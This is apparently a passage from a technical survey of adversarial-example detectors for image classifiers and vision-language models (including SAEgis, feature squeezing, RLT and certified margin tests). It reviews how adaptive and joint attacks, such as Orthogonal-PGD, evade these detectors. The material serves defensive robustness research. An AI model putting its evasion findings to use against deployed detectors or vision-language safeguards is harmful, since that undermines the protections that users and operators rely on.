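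AdvJudge learned from FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner examples. Combining nine scores is likely to help against those three attacks, because training can find which changes expose which attack. But there is no reason to expect the learned weights to be right for a fourth attack. All nine scores also rely on the prediction being unstable, and a high-κ example might keep its label through all nine changes.

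ENAD did much better on attacks it had trained on, winning 22 of 24 tests, than on new attacks, where it won 7 of 18. PACA handled new attacks better. When Chen and colleagues trained it on one attack at a time and tested it on the others, it transferred far better than steganalysis features, which often fell to about 50% accuracy. Training on either L1 attack worked well for the rest, possibly because L1 examples contain both concentrated pixel changes and reduced confidence, so training on them develops both streams. FGSM examples are easy for almost any feature detector, so training ENAD on them does little to favor scores that would also work on harder attacks.

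A threshold set only on clean images avoids this problem because it does not depend on a list of attacks. MagNet, MixDefense and the simpler version of Attack as Defense all set their thresholds this way. They can still miss an unknown attack, but not because a fusion model has learned to ignore the detector that would have caught it. The disadvantage of the OR rule is that it discards evidence too weak to cross any single detector's threshold.

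Detecting an attack left out of training is also easier than it sounds, because that attack is usually another published method designed without the detector in mind. An adaptive attacker is harder to anticipate, since they choose the attack after studying the defence.

### Transfer across attacks and image types in 2026

SAEgis combines signals without learned weights. It detects adversarial attacks on vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. An attacker can alter a photograph so that such a model describes something else. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) introduces SAEgis and tests it on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL.

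SAEgis trains a sparse autoencoder on ordinary images to reconstruct a model's internal signals from 32,768 features, of which only 64 can be active at once. It then compares 800 clean images with 100 attacked ones and picks the 256 features whose activity increases most under attack. For a new image, it counts how many of these 256 features are active in each part of the image and averages the counts. The threshold for this average is meant to flag 2% of clean images, but it is set using only 100 images, so it depends on the two or three highest averages.

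The developers also tried using the reconstruction error, as MagNet does, but it hardly differed between clean and attacked images.

The full version averages the counts from three layers: vision blocks 0 and 10, which process the image, and the projection layer, which passes the result to the language model. In the experiment below, the developers chose the features using SSA-CWA, an older attack, then tested on M-Attack, a stronger one. The images were medical, 100 clean and 100 attacked. The last column is calculated from the published detection rates and the share of alarms that were correct.

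| Layers used | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Vision block 0 | 83% | 2% |
| Vision block 10 | 56% | 0% |
| Projection layer | 30% | 1% |
| Vision blocks 0 and 10 | 79% | 1% |
| Vision block 0 and projection layer | 90% | 3% |
| Vision block 10 and projection layer | 88% | 2% |
| All three | 90% | 2% |

The projection layer was the weakest alone, but adding it to either vision block helped. Together with block 10, it flagged 88% of attacked images. The OR rule could have flagged at most 86%, even if the two layers had never caught the same image, so averaging must have flagged some images that neither layer flagged alone. The two vision blocks together did slightly worse than block 0 alone, by only four images. As with ENAD, a second signal seems to help more when it measures something different from the first.

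Combining layers also helps without sparse features. A simpler detector compared the model's internal signals directly with the averages for clean and attacked images. On one set of everyday photographs, it caught 4% of M-Attack examples when it used the projection layer alone and 100% when it used several layers.

Detection was harder when the type of image changed. The developers chose features and thresholds on one dataset and tested on another. Across these tests, SAEgis averaged an F1 score of 0.94 with three layers and 0.88 with one, while the simpler detector with several layers averaged 0.82. When moving from everyday to medical images with SSA-CWA, using three layers reduced false alarms from about 41% to 13%.

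In the opposite direction, combining layers sometimes raised the false positive rate. After setup on medical images and M-Attack, the projection layer alone wrongly flagged about 2% of clean everyday photographs, while the three-layer version flagged about 19%. With another recent attack, FOA-Attack, the three-layer version flagged about 22%, eleven times the intended 2%. A threshold based on clean images controls false positives only if later images resemble them. Weighting the layers equally avoids fitting the combination to one attack but doesn't protect it from a change in the images.

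The test of transfer between attacks is also fairly narrow. It covers transfer from SSA-CWA to M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which have similar designs and activate almost the same features. The developers picked the three layers partly from results with FOA-Attack on medical images, so this attack was not entirely new to the system. No experiment includes an attacker who tries to keep the feature counts low.

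## Combined detectors attacked as a whole

Most of the combinations described so far were not tested against an attacker who targeted all their parts at once. MagNet was, and it failed after a modest increase in distortion. Zhao and colleagues did not try a joint attack on their attack-cost test and its autoencoder. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) devoted *Adversarial Example Defenses* to joint attacks, asking whether several weak defences combine into a strong one.

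They tested three combinations: feature squeezing, an ensemble of specialist classifiers, and three unrelated detectors under the OR rule. Their attacker knew the classifier, the defence and all the parameters. For each test they drew 100 random images, dropped any that the classifier already got wrong, and used the Carlini-Wagner method to look for a small L2 change that beat the whole system. They therefore measured how much distortion was needed to evade the system rather than the share of adversarial images it flagged.

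### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing, a detector by Xu, Evans and Qi, compares the classifier's output on an image with its output on two simplified copies. The first copy has fewer brightness levels, which removes small changes to many pixels. With 3 bits per colour value there are only eight levels, so 0.43 and 0.45 both become 3/7. The second copy goes through a median filter, which removes large changes to a few pixels by replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. If one pixel in a 3 by 3 block jumps from 0 to 0.9 while the other eight stay at 0, the median is still 0.

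The detector takes the class probabilities for all three versions, calculates the L1 distance between each pair, and uses the largest distance as its score. Suppose the model gives the original image 90% for "7" and 10% for "1", but gives one copy 20% and 80%. The L1 distance between them is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, far above the threshold of about 0.31 that Xu and colleagues used on MNIST.

The detector uses both copies to test whether a prediction stays the same after a harmless change, so it is a small-distortion detector. Its parts complement each other by removing perturbations of different shapes, rather than different overall sizes. Against FGSM and JSMA attackers who were unaware of it, the detector was 99.74% accurate on an equal mix of clean and attacked images.

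He and colleagues then attacked each step alone and the detector as a whole. They succeeded on every image, with these mean L2 distortions:

| What the attack had to get past | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Classifier after a 2 × 2 median filter | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Classifier after reducing brightness levels | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Full detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

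The median filter gave almost no protection. A larger 5 by 5 filter even made MNIST digits easier to attack, with a mean distortion of 0.61. Reducing the number of brightness levels helped much more, especially on MNIST, where only black and white remained. Changing a background pixel then has no effect until it passes the halfway point between the two. Pushing about 60 black pixels that far takes a distortion of 3.86.

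Fooling the full detector on MNIST took 23% more distortion than fooling its stronger part, and more than three times as much as fooling the classifier alone. He et al. call the changes very small, but a distortion of 4.76 is above the level at which Carlini and Wagner thought people would begin to notice. MNIST suits this defence unusually well, because its digits are nearly black and white and lose little when simplified.

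On CIFAR-10, beating the whole detector took less distortion than beating one of its parts, the reduction in brightness levels, probably because the attack on that single step was inefficient. Rounding leaves no gradient to follow, so that attack relied on repeated random starts and on finding working images by chance. An example that passes the full detector gets similar outputs with and without the reduction, so it should nearly always fool the classifier after that step too. The distortion needed to beat the single step is therefore probably no higher than 0.601. The examples that beat the full detector also had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the original images, so the detector rated them as more normal than the originals.

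### An ensemble of specialists

Abbasi and Gagné designed the second combination, which He and colleagues tested on MNIST. Its 21 classifiers are a generalist, which chooses among all ten digits, and a pair of specialists for each digit. One specialist in the pair covers the digits that FGSM most often turns that digit into, and the other covers the rest. Every digit is covered by exactly one specialist in each pair, so ten specialists can vote for it. The system assigns full confidence to a label only if the generalist and all ten of that label's specialists choose it, and it treats low agreement as a sign of attack.

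An attacker therefore has to fool 11 networks into the same wrong answer. He et al. did so on every image, with a mean L2 distortion of 2.50, which is 81% more than the 1.38 needed for an ordinary classifier. Some of that increase probably comes from the attack's harder goal. It aimed for one randomly chosen wrong digit, whereas the attacks on the ordinary classifier appear to have accepted any wrong digit. When the target was a digit that FGSM often produces, the mean was only 1.86, even though the specialists were built around those confusions.

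### Three unrelated detectors

For the third combination, He and colleagues joined three CIFAR-10 detectors. The detector by Gong and colleagues is a network trained to tell clean images from adversarial ones. The one by Metzen and colleagues is a similar network trained on the classifier's inner layers. The one by Feinman and colleagues estimates how common an input's features are in the last hidden layer. Carlini and Wagner had already evaded each detector separately.

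The combination rejected an image if any of its three detectors flagged it. Fooling the classifier alone took a mean L2 distortion of 0.11. Fooling the classifier and all three detectors took 0.18, about 60% more, but the changes were still imperceptible. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a distortion of 0.18 changes each value by less than one brightness level out of 255. The strongest of the three detectors required only slightly less distortion by itself.

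He and colleagues suspected that examples made for one detector also fool the others. They checked this by attacking each detector alone:

| Examples made to fool | Also passed Gong | Also passed Metzen | Also passed Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The Feinman detector added very little to the other two, since it missed at least 92% of the examples made to evade them. In the table, 51% of the examples made for the Metzen detector passed Gong and 92% passed Feinman, so between 43% and 51% must have passed both. An attacker who studied only the Metzen detector would therefore have beaten all three that often.

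Transfer was much weaker in the other direction. At most 18% of the examples made for the Feinman detector could have passed all three detectors. The joint attack still succeeded with a distortion of 0.18, so low transfer does not establish that the detectors complement each other well. It shows that the other detectors catch most examples from one particular attack, but a different attack might still find examples that evade all three.

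### Why complementary detectors can fail together

An attacker can get past an OR rule with just one misclassified input that every detector accepts. The sketch below shows a made-up attack on an image protected by a large-distortion detector and a small-distortion detector. Distortion increases from left to right, and the wrong class's lead increases from bottom to top. A dash marks a lead that the attacker cannot reach at that distortion. The other cells show which detector flags the input.

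| Lead of the wrong class | Distortion 1 | Distortion 2 | Distortion 3 | Distortion 4 | Distortion 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | – | **accepted** | large | large |
| 4 | – | – | **accepted** | large | large |
| 3 | – | **accepted** | **accepted** | large | large |
| 2 | – | small | small | both | both |
| 1 | small | small | small | both | both |

The small-distortion detector accepts the top three rows, and the large-distortion detector accepts the left three columns. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes ends in the bottom row. One that raises the lead without limiting distortion ends at the top right. The pair catches both, so a test with only those two attacks would flag 100% of the adversarial examples. But both detectors accept the cells at the top left, and the attacker can reach four of them.

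Tightening the thresholds would shrink the overlap but cause more false alarms. The defender can also make the classifier harder to fool. If every lead took two more units of distortion, the attacker could reach a lead of only 1 at distortion 3 and a lead of 3 at distortion 4. None of the four accepted cells would then be within reach, even though neither detector had changed. Attack as Defense seems to have benefited in this way from adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

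The sketch has two dimensions, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values that an attacker can adjust. Many images can have the same distortion and lead, and a detector might accept some of them and reject others. This usually favours the attacker, who can search for one that the detector accepts.

### Two tests that should conflict

A defender might avoid this problem by choosing two tests that pull an attacker in opposite directions. Hu, Yu and colleagues tried this in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019). Their detector accepts an input only if it has both of these properties:

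- Its class probabilities hardly change when the defender adds random noise.
- An ordinary attack can change its label within a set number of steps.

The second rule is compatible with Attack as Defense, even though Attack as Defense flags inputs for being *easy* to attack. Attack as Defense catches adversarial examples just past the boundary, while the step limit catches those far past it and leaves the nearer ones to the noise test. For an adversarial example to withstand noise, the attacker should have to move it away from the boundary, but moving it too far breaks the step limit.

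Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that adversarial examples can easily meet both requirements. Their examples were far enough from the boundary to withstand noise and close enough to be easy to attack. Within the distortion limits that Hu and colleagues had set, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the examples.

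A short calculation suggests why the conflict is weak. Suppose the boundary near a CIFAR-10 image is roughly flat and 0.15 away in L2. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per value has a total L2 norm of about 2.8, many times the distance to the boundary, but nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary. The component perpendicular to the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.05, so the noise carries the image across about once in 700 tries. An attack that moves straight toward the boundary only has to travel 0.15. An input can therefore be stable under heavy noise and still be very easy to attack. Clean images must have both properties to pass the detector, and an adversarial example can have both too.

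Hu and colleagues had tested adaptive attacks themselves, using an objective that summed four separate goals. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any attack could make progress on all four at once. They also noticed that two standard versions of the basic attack succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time, although their success rates normally differ by a few percentage points. They traced the gap to the attack code, which took tiny steps whenever the classifier was confident. The detector used the same code to count steps, so the count was a poor measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues thought the defence would probably have worked better with standard steps, but did not test that version.

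The detector also did poorly in a later comparison, where the attacks did not target it. On CIFAR-10, *A Few Large Shifts* reports an AUROC of 95.8% against Square, but only 58.6% against PGD and 53.6% against AutoAttack.

### Failed attacks as evidence

The two-criteria detector was one of 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, all from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the original papers had reported adaptive attacks, but stronger attacks bypassed all 13 defences. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) examined another set of 13 published defences, including three detectors. Its test of attack strength showed that the original evaluations of 11 defences had been too weak. Other researchers had already broken nine of those, and the paper broke the remaining two. A developer's failure to break their own combination is therefore limited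 evidence that it is secure.

Attacks on detectors are particularly easy to get wrong because they have at least two goals. According to *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021), an attack that simply adds these goals together often uses its distortion budget on one it has already met. The paper's Orthogonal-PGD attack, which was used against ContraNet, avoids much of this waste.

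Bryniarski and colleagues used this attack on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. In every case, the protected classifier's accuracy fell to 0%, and the detector's AUROC was below 50%, worse than guessing. One of the four detectors plants recognisable traps in the classifier during training. Its original paper had reported an attack success rate of 2%, but the new attack succeeded every time within the same distortion limit.

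The table gives the share of attacks that failed at a 5% false-positive rate, as *A Few Large Shifts* reports it. The last two detectors are newer than the attack.

| Detector | L-infinity limit 0.01 | L-infinity limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor | 0% | 0% |
| SPAM | 1.2% | 0% |
| SID | 6.9% | 0% |
| DLA | 62.6% | 0% |
| BEYOND | 88.4% | 13.8% |
| RLT, from *A Few Large Shifts* | 75.4% | 33.7% |

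DLA, which uses the classifier's inner layers, stopped most attacks at the smaller limit, so whether a detector counts as "defeated" depends on the distortion allowed. The original four are single detectors, but the result also matters for combinations because every added detector gives the attacker another goal. A poorly designed attack may fail because it balances those goals badly, which makes the defence look stronger than it would against a better search.

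Some defences lost only part of their protection. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 system by Yin and colleagues that has a separate detector for each class, trained on adversarial examples. At a 5% false-positive rate and a perturbation limit of 8/255, robust accuracy fell from the published 30% to 11% for the first version of the system and from 55% to 37% for the second. Longer attacks and more random starts lowered the results by only one more percentage point, so Tramèr and colleagues thought these figures were close to final. Even 37% was below what ordinary adversarial training achieves without detectors.

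Adding a defence to a hardened classifier can do harm in other ways too. ME-Net, another of the 13 defences, deletes random pixels and fills them in before classification. A network using both ME-Net and adversarial training classified 32% of attacked images correctly, compared with over 40% for the same network with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues think the attack used in training was too weak to prepare the combined system for stronger attacks.

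### Detecting inconsistencies between layers

RLT combines two tests of the classifier's inner layers and learns only from clean images. It is based on the idea that an attack starts as a faint change and then grows suddenly at a few layers. Across 12 pairings of datasets and classifiers, the growth exceeded its normal range in at least one layer for 87.5% of attacked images. Harmless crops, flips and noise caused this 3.6% of the time.

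The first test, Recovery Testing (RT), uses small networks to reconstruct the signals in earlier layers from those in the last layer. The score is high when the reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. The second, Logit-layer Testing (LT), changes the image slightly and compares the resulting change in the output with the change in the inner signals. The score is high when the prediction is unstable even though the inner signals have hardly changed.

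As the distortion limit rose, RT generally improved and LT often declined, so this is close to a pairing of a large-distortion detector with a small-distortion one. To combine them, RLT finds where each score would fall on a bell curve of clean images, then adds the squares:

RLT = z(RT)² + z(LT)²

If an image is at the 99th percentile on RT and in the middle on LT, the total is 2.33² + 0² = 5.4. If it is at the 95th percentile on both, the total is 1.64² + 1.64², also 5.4. Two moderately high scores can therefore count as much as one very high score, unlike under the OR rule. Because the scores are squared, an unusually low score also raises the total, so an attacker can't evade detection just by pushing both scores as low as possible.

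When attackers were unaware of it, RLT had an AUROC of 99.85% for FGSM and 99.99% for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. For Square, RLT, which combines RT and LT, did worse than LT alone (96.0% versus 97.5%) because RT reached only 85.4%.

#### What the combination added under attack

The developers also tested attackers with full knowledge of the detector, at a limit of 8/255. They used Orthogonal-PGD and a weighted attack, which adds a penalty for the detector's score. The table shows the system's robust accuracy, the share of attacks that failed to fool the classifier or triggered the detector. Each attack targeted the score in its row.

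| Score used | Orthogonal-PGD, 5% false positives | Orthogonal-PGD, 50% false positives | Weighted attack, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT alone | 17.2% | 56.2% | 75.6% |
| LT alone | 17.1% | 55.3% | 46.5% |
| RLT | 33.7% | 80.8% | 68.5% |

Under Orthogonal-PGD, combining the tests nearly doubled robust accuracy at 5% false positives, but under the weighted attack, RT alone did better than the combined RLT. An attacker would choose whichever attack works best, so the fairest comparison uses the lowest result in each row. At 50% false positives, the lowest results are 56.2% for RT, 46.5% for LT and 68.5% for RLT. This puts RLT 12 points ahead of RT alone, but at a setting that rejects half of normal inputs, which no real system could do.

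The gain is less certain at a 5% false positive rate. The weighted attack reduced RLT to between 20.7% and 23.4%, depending on how much weight it gave to evading the detector. This is only about 4 to 6 points above the 17% for either part under Orthogonal-PGD, and the developers do not report the weighted attack on the separate parts at this rate. The lowest figure came with the highest weight they tried, so an even higher weight might have reduced it further. That figure is also an average over five runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the runs differed only in where the attack started, an attacker could make several attempts and keep whichever one worked.

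The developers also measured whether the attacker's goals conflict by comparing the pixel changes needed for each goal, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). Most of the conflict was between fooling the classifier further and lowering the RT score, with a median of −0.76 over 1,000 successful PGD examples. Lowering RT and lowering LT had a median of −0.05, so evading one test neither helped nor hindered evading the other.

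#### Adding a hardened classifier

When the developers replaced the ordinary classifier with one trained on adversarial examples, robust accuracy under the weighted attack rose from at most 23% to about 93%, again at 5% false positives. This gain is by far the largest in the paper, but much of it does not depend on RLT. At 25% false positives, a similar change raised the robust accuracy of BEYOND, a detector that relies on a large separate network, from 19% to 93%, and that of a detector by Mao and colleagues from 19% to 75%.

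The figure of 93% may also be too high. In another experiment in the same paper, a hardened classifier alone withstood 55.9% of adaptive attacks, and adding RLT raised this to 83.1%, though the paper gives no false-positive rate for this result. If the classifier and detector had failed independently, the combined figure would have been 88.1%. The shortfall means RLT tended to flag attacks that the classifier already withstood.

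Tramèr's method for turning a detector into a classifier provides a rough check. The 93% covers only images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. If those make up 85% of clean images, the result implies a classifier that is right on 74% to 79% of images at 4/255. The best classifier known in 2021 reached about 79%, so the claim is possible, but it leaves little room for a better attack to go unnoticed.

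RLT's false-positive rate also depends on the type of image. A threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images flagged 35% of noisy images and 79% of pixelated ones. Setting new thresholds on similarly noisy or pixelated images brought both rates back to about 5%.

### Training a verifier on joint attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, built the hardened network into the detector instead. They leave the original classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, on attacks that try to fool both networks. For each input, the classifier chooses a label and the verifier calculates how probable that label is. The anomaly score is

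A(x) = 1 − (verifier's probability for the classifier's label)

If the classifier labels an image "cat" and the verifier gives "cat" a probability of 3%, the score is 0.97. Each class has its own threshold, which rejects about 5% of clean images.

The method also uses activation signatures, which record the classifier activations that best separate real members of a class from adversarial examples aimed at that class. During training, the attack optimizes its examples to match the signature of the target class, so the verifier learns from examples whose activations look normal. The finished detector does not use the signatures.

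Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked their verifier and four simpler detectors, each with an attack aimed at its own score. These are the shares of successful adversarial examples that went undetected at an L-infinity limit of 8/255:

| Dataset | Verifier | Four simpler detectors |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 98–100% |
| SVHN | 57% | 97–99% |
| STL-10 | 51% | 99.7–100% |

The verifier flagged between 43% and 49% of attacks that almost always succeeded against the other detectors. Two other L-infinity attacks, neither used in training, gave almost the same results. However, all the attacks had to produce a particular wrong label, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for RLT. An attacker who would accept any wrong label should succeed more often.

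Nearly all the benefit came from training on joint attacks. Without it, 99.8% of CIFAR-10 examples went undetected, compared with 53.8% for the full method in that test. The signatures made detection slightly worse, raising the share of undetected CIFAR-10 examples from 51% to 57%, but they improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

The system in effect pairs an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one, the verifier, and rejects inputs on which they disagree. The ordinary classifier keeps its accuracy of about 93% on CIFAR-10, while the verifier, at about 86%, is used only to check the label. An attacker must make both networks predict the same wrong class, and the verifier is harder to fool, so the system's protection depends on how well adversarial training works.

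Tests with an L2 limit of 3.0 showed the weaknesses of that training. About 95% of examples went undetected on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only 38% on STL-10. The difference may be due to image size as much as to the norm. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distortion of only 1.7, so a limit of 3.0 allowed much larger changes than the verifier had trained on. STL-10 images are normally 96 by 96 pixels, where the same change gives 5.2, so the limit was comparatively strict. On the smaller images, a large-distortion detector might catch the attacks that got through, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not test the verifier with one.

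## A margin test with a certified distortion budget

When an attack on a detector fails, a better attack might still succeed. A proof can rule that out if its assumptions hold. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (October 2026), builds a small-distortion detector on such a proof. The defender announces an L2 budget, and the detector aims to reject every input whose label an attacker has changed with a distortion within that budget. The method leaves the classifier unchanged.

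### Why a small attack cannot produce a confident error

The proof makes exact the earlier point that a small attack cannot get far past a class boundary. Suppose the gap between any two class scores can change by at most L for each unit of distortion. An attack d, of size at most e, changes the label of an image x from "truck" to "bird". Before the attack, "truck" leads "bird" by at least the clean margin, q(x). Afterwards, "bird" leads "truck" by at least the wrong-class margin, q(x + d). The gap between the two scores has therefore moved by at least the sum of the margins, and it cannot have moved by more than L × e:

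q(x) + q(x + d) ≤ L × e

With L = 10 and e = 0.5, the gap can move by at most 5 points. If "truck" starts 2 points ahead, the attacker uses 2 points closing the gap, so "bird" can end up at most 3 points ahead. If "truck" starts 6 points ahead, no attack within the budget can change the label.

The detector receives only the altered image, so it cannot use the fact that the clean margin was 2. To be safe, it has to allow for a clean margin of 0 and reject every input with a margin of 5 or less, including the clean truck. An input with a margin above 5 can pass because every image within 0.5 of it, including any original that an attacker started from, has the same label.

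A threshold of 2.5 would be enough if the defender only needed to protect clean images that pass the detector. An attack on an image with a margin of 3 can reach a wrong-class margin of at most 2, so the detector rejects the adversarial version. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) trains classifiers that refuse inputs near a boundary in this way. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certification, describes the refused inputs as a gap between the classes that is too wide for an attack within the budget to cross. The lower threshold does not protect a clean image with a margin of 2, since the detector would reject the original but accept an adversarial version with a margin of 3. Zhang and colleagues want to catch attacks on every clean image, which requires a threshold of 5.

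### What the certificate assumes

The full guarantee needs a value of L that holds for every possible input. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed around such limits, every ordinary feed-forward network without attention layers has such a value. The difficulty is knowing what it is and making the margins large enough for it to be useful. If the lowest value anyone could prove were 1,000, the threshold in the example would be 500, and the detector would reject nearly every input.

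Some networks are designed to have a known, low L, which a user can check before relying on the detector. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a program that calculates these limits and comes with a proof that its code is correct. For one MNIST network, it certified 95.74% of the 10,000 test images at a distortion of 0.3.

For ordinary classifiers, Zhang and colleagues estimate L separately for each input. The detector attacks the input for up to ten steps within the budget, stopping if the label changes. It estimates L by dividing the resulting fall in the margin by e, then applies the inequality using the attacked copy's margin in place of the clean input's margin, which is unknown.

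Suppose an input has a margin of 3 and the detector's attack lowers it to −1, meaning that another class now leads by 1. The margin fell by 4, so the estimate of L is 8 and L × e is 4. The two margins add up to 2, which is below 4, so the detector rejects the input. If the attack lowers the margin only to 1, L × e is 2 and the margins add up to 4, so the input passes. The detector therefore rejects an input exactly when its own attack changes the label. The test closely resembles Attack as Defense, but uses a fixed distance instead of a count of steps.

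A second version also moves the input in the opposite direction, to a nearby point with a higher margin, and estimates L between that point and the attacked copy. Like the first, it rejects every input whose label the attack changes, and it can reject a few more.

The certificate covers an adversarial example only if the estimate of L is high enough. For the first version, it must be at least

(q(x) + q(x + d)) / size of d

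The second version has a similar condition. Both conditions involve the clean margin, which researchers can calculate because they have the original image. A user with a live input does not have that image and so cannot check either condition. The detector rejects every example that meets the condition, so the certificate never covers an input that the detector accepts. The "certified share" in the results below is the percentage of successful attacks in a test set that the proof guaranteed the detector would reject.

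The detector can still work well without a certificate. Any adversarial example made within the budget lies within e of the original image, which has a different label, so a complete search within e of the example would always find a label change. The first version misses such an attack only when its ten-step search fails to find that change.

### Detection and false alarms

Zhang and colleagues tested the fully certified rule on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a network with a known L. The rule rejects every successful attack within the budget, but at a budget of 0.1 it also rejected 10.5% of clean images. That share rose to 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0.

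They present these rates as an improvement on rejecting any image whose certified radius is smaller than the budget, which flagged 22%, 59%, 86% and 100%. But the standard radius is the margin divided by L, so the two rules should reject the same images. The lower rates are roughly what the radius rule would give at half the budget, so the difference may come from a factor of two in the calculations. If so, either the radius rule is needlessly strict or the margin test is too lenient for its guarantee.

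The next table shows results for ordinary classifiers with an estimated L. Each cell lists the result for the first version of the detector, then the second. The attacks were made with BIM and did not target the detector.

| Dataset and classifier | L2 budget | Attacks flagged | Clean images flagged | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.5 | 100% / 100% | 8.0% / 8.5% | 94% / 86% |
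| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 2.0 | 100% / 100% | 47.0% / 47.5% | 98% / 75% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.1 | 100% / 100% | 29.5% / 29.9% | 76% / 75% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.5 | 100% / 100% | 92.7% / 93.6% | 83% / 79% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 99.5% / 99.7% | 9.0% / 9.4% | 20% / 64% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 99.8% / 99.8% | 54.8% / 53.5% | 42% / 76% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.1 | 97.4% / 100% | 2.8% / 3.6% | 35% / 63% |
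| ImageNet, vision transformer | 1.0 | 98.0% / 99.3% | 25.0% / 26.6% | 59% / 78% |

Detection was nearly perfect, but the budgets are small. At budgets of 2.0 on MNIST and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, close to the mean distortions that Carlini and Wagner needed to fool unprotected classifiers, the detector rejects about half of all clean images. The usual L-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows an L2 distortion of up to 1.7, but the detector rejects more than 99% of clean images at a budget of 1.0. An L-infinity version rejected 90.5% of clean images at a budget of 2/255.

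False alarms are less common on ImageNet, though a budget of 1.0 there is only about a twelfth of the L2 distortion from changing every value by 8/255. With the vision transformer at a budget of 0.1, the second version did better than the journal version of Attack as Defense, which caught 89.5% of attacks and flagged 11.2% of clean images. At 1.0, the second version still caught more attacks than Attack as Defense but flagged more than twice as many clean images.

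Adversarial training helps because it increases the margins of clean images. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5, it reduced the second version's false-positive rate from 93.6% to 32.2%, while that version still detected over 99% of attacks.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a stronger estimate, which searches for several attacked copies and uses the highest L. It raised the certified share by 14.5 to 34.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and from 20% to 87% for the first version on ImageNet at a budget of 0.1. It also raised the false positive rate by up to 7.3 percentage points and took about twice as long to run. Detection rates hardly changed, so most of the benefit came from certifying rejections that the detector was already making.

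#### The detector-aware attack

To test the detector against an attacker who knows about it, the paper makes the wrong-class margin as large as possible within the distortion budget. It reports results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not for MNIST.

| Dataset | L2 budget | Attacks that fool the classifier | Of those, flagged (first / second version) | Certified share, second version, standard → stronger estimate |
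|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 26.1% | 100% / 100% | 8.5% → 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 98.5% | 100% / 100% | 30.5% → 99.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 14.1% | 87.4% / 99.0% | 11.6% → 92.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 46.6% | 94.0% / 98.0% | 25.4% → 95.7% |

At most 2.8% of all ImageNet attempts both fooled the classifier and evaded the first version, and at most 0.9% both fooled it and evaded the second. These figures are low partly because many attempts never fooled the classifier. At a budget of 0.1, about one in eight of the attempts that fooled it evaded the first version.

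With the standard estimate, the certified share fell sharply. On CIFAR-10 at 0.1, it was 75% against ordinary attacks but 8.5% against this one. A larger wrong-class margin raises the value of L that the proof requires, so the attack made the certificate harder to obtain even when it did not evade detection.

The attack also did not target the detector's search. An attacker could look for images from which the search's ten steps do not reach another label, even though the original image is within reach. The proof rules this out if L is valid for the whole network, but not if L is only estimated, so the low evasion rates are evidence only about the attack that Zhang and colleagues tried.

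### Attacks larger than the budget

Zhang and colleagues make no claim about attacks that exceed the budget. In the truck example, an attack of size 1 could give "bird" a lead of 8, above the rejection threshold of 5.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, almost always give high-confidence predictions far from their training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that eventually dominates as an input moves away from that data. The extra class offers limited protection for images, because pixel values have a fixed range and an attacker may never need to move an input that far.

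To close the gap, a large-distortion detector would have to reject every misclassified input that is more than e from its original and has a margin above L × e. If its guarantee began at a distortion of 1.5 and the margin test's ended at 0.5, attacks with distortions between 0.5 and 1.5 could still get through. Both guarantees would also have to use the same norm. An L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 covers a change of only about 2.3/255 to every value, so most L-infinity attacks at 8/255 would fall outside it.

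A threshold on how unusual an image looks cannot provide this guarantee. An attacker could replace the truck photograph with a genuine photograph of a bird. The new image is far from the original and has a different label, probably with a large margin, but it looks normal. A detector that accepts this photograph from an honest user must also accept it from an attacker, because the pixels are the same.

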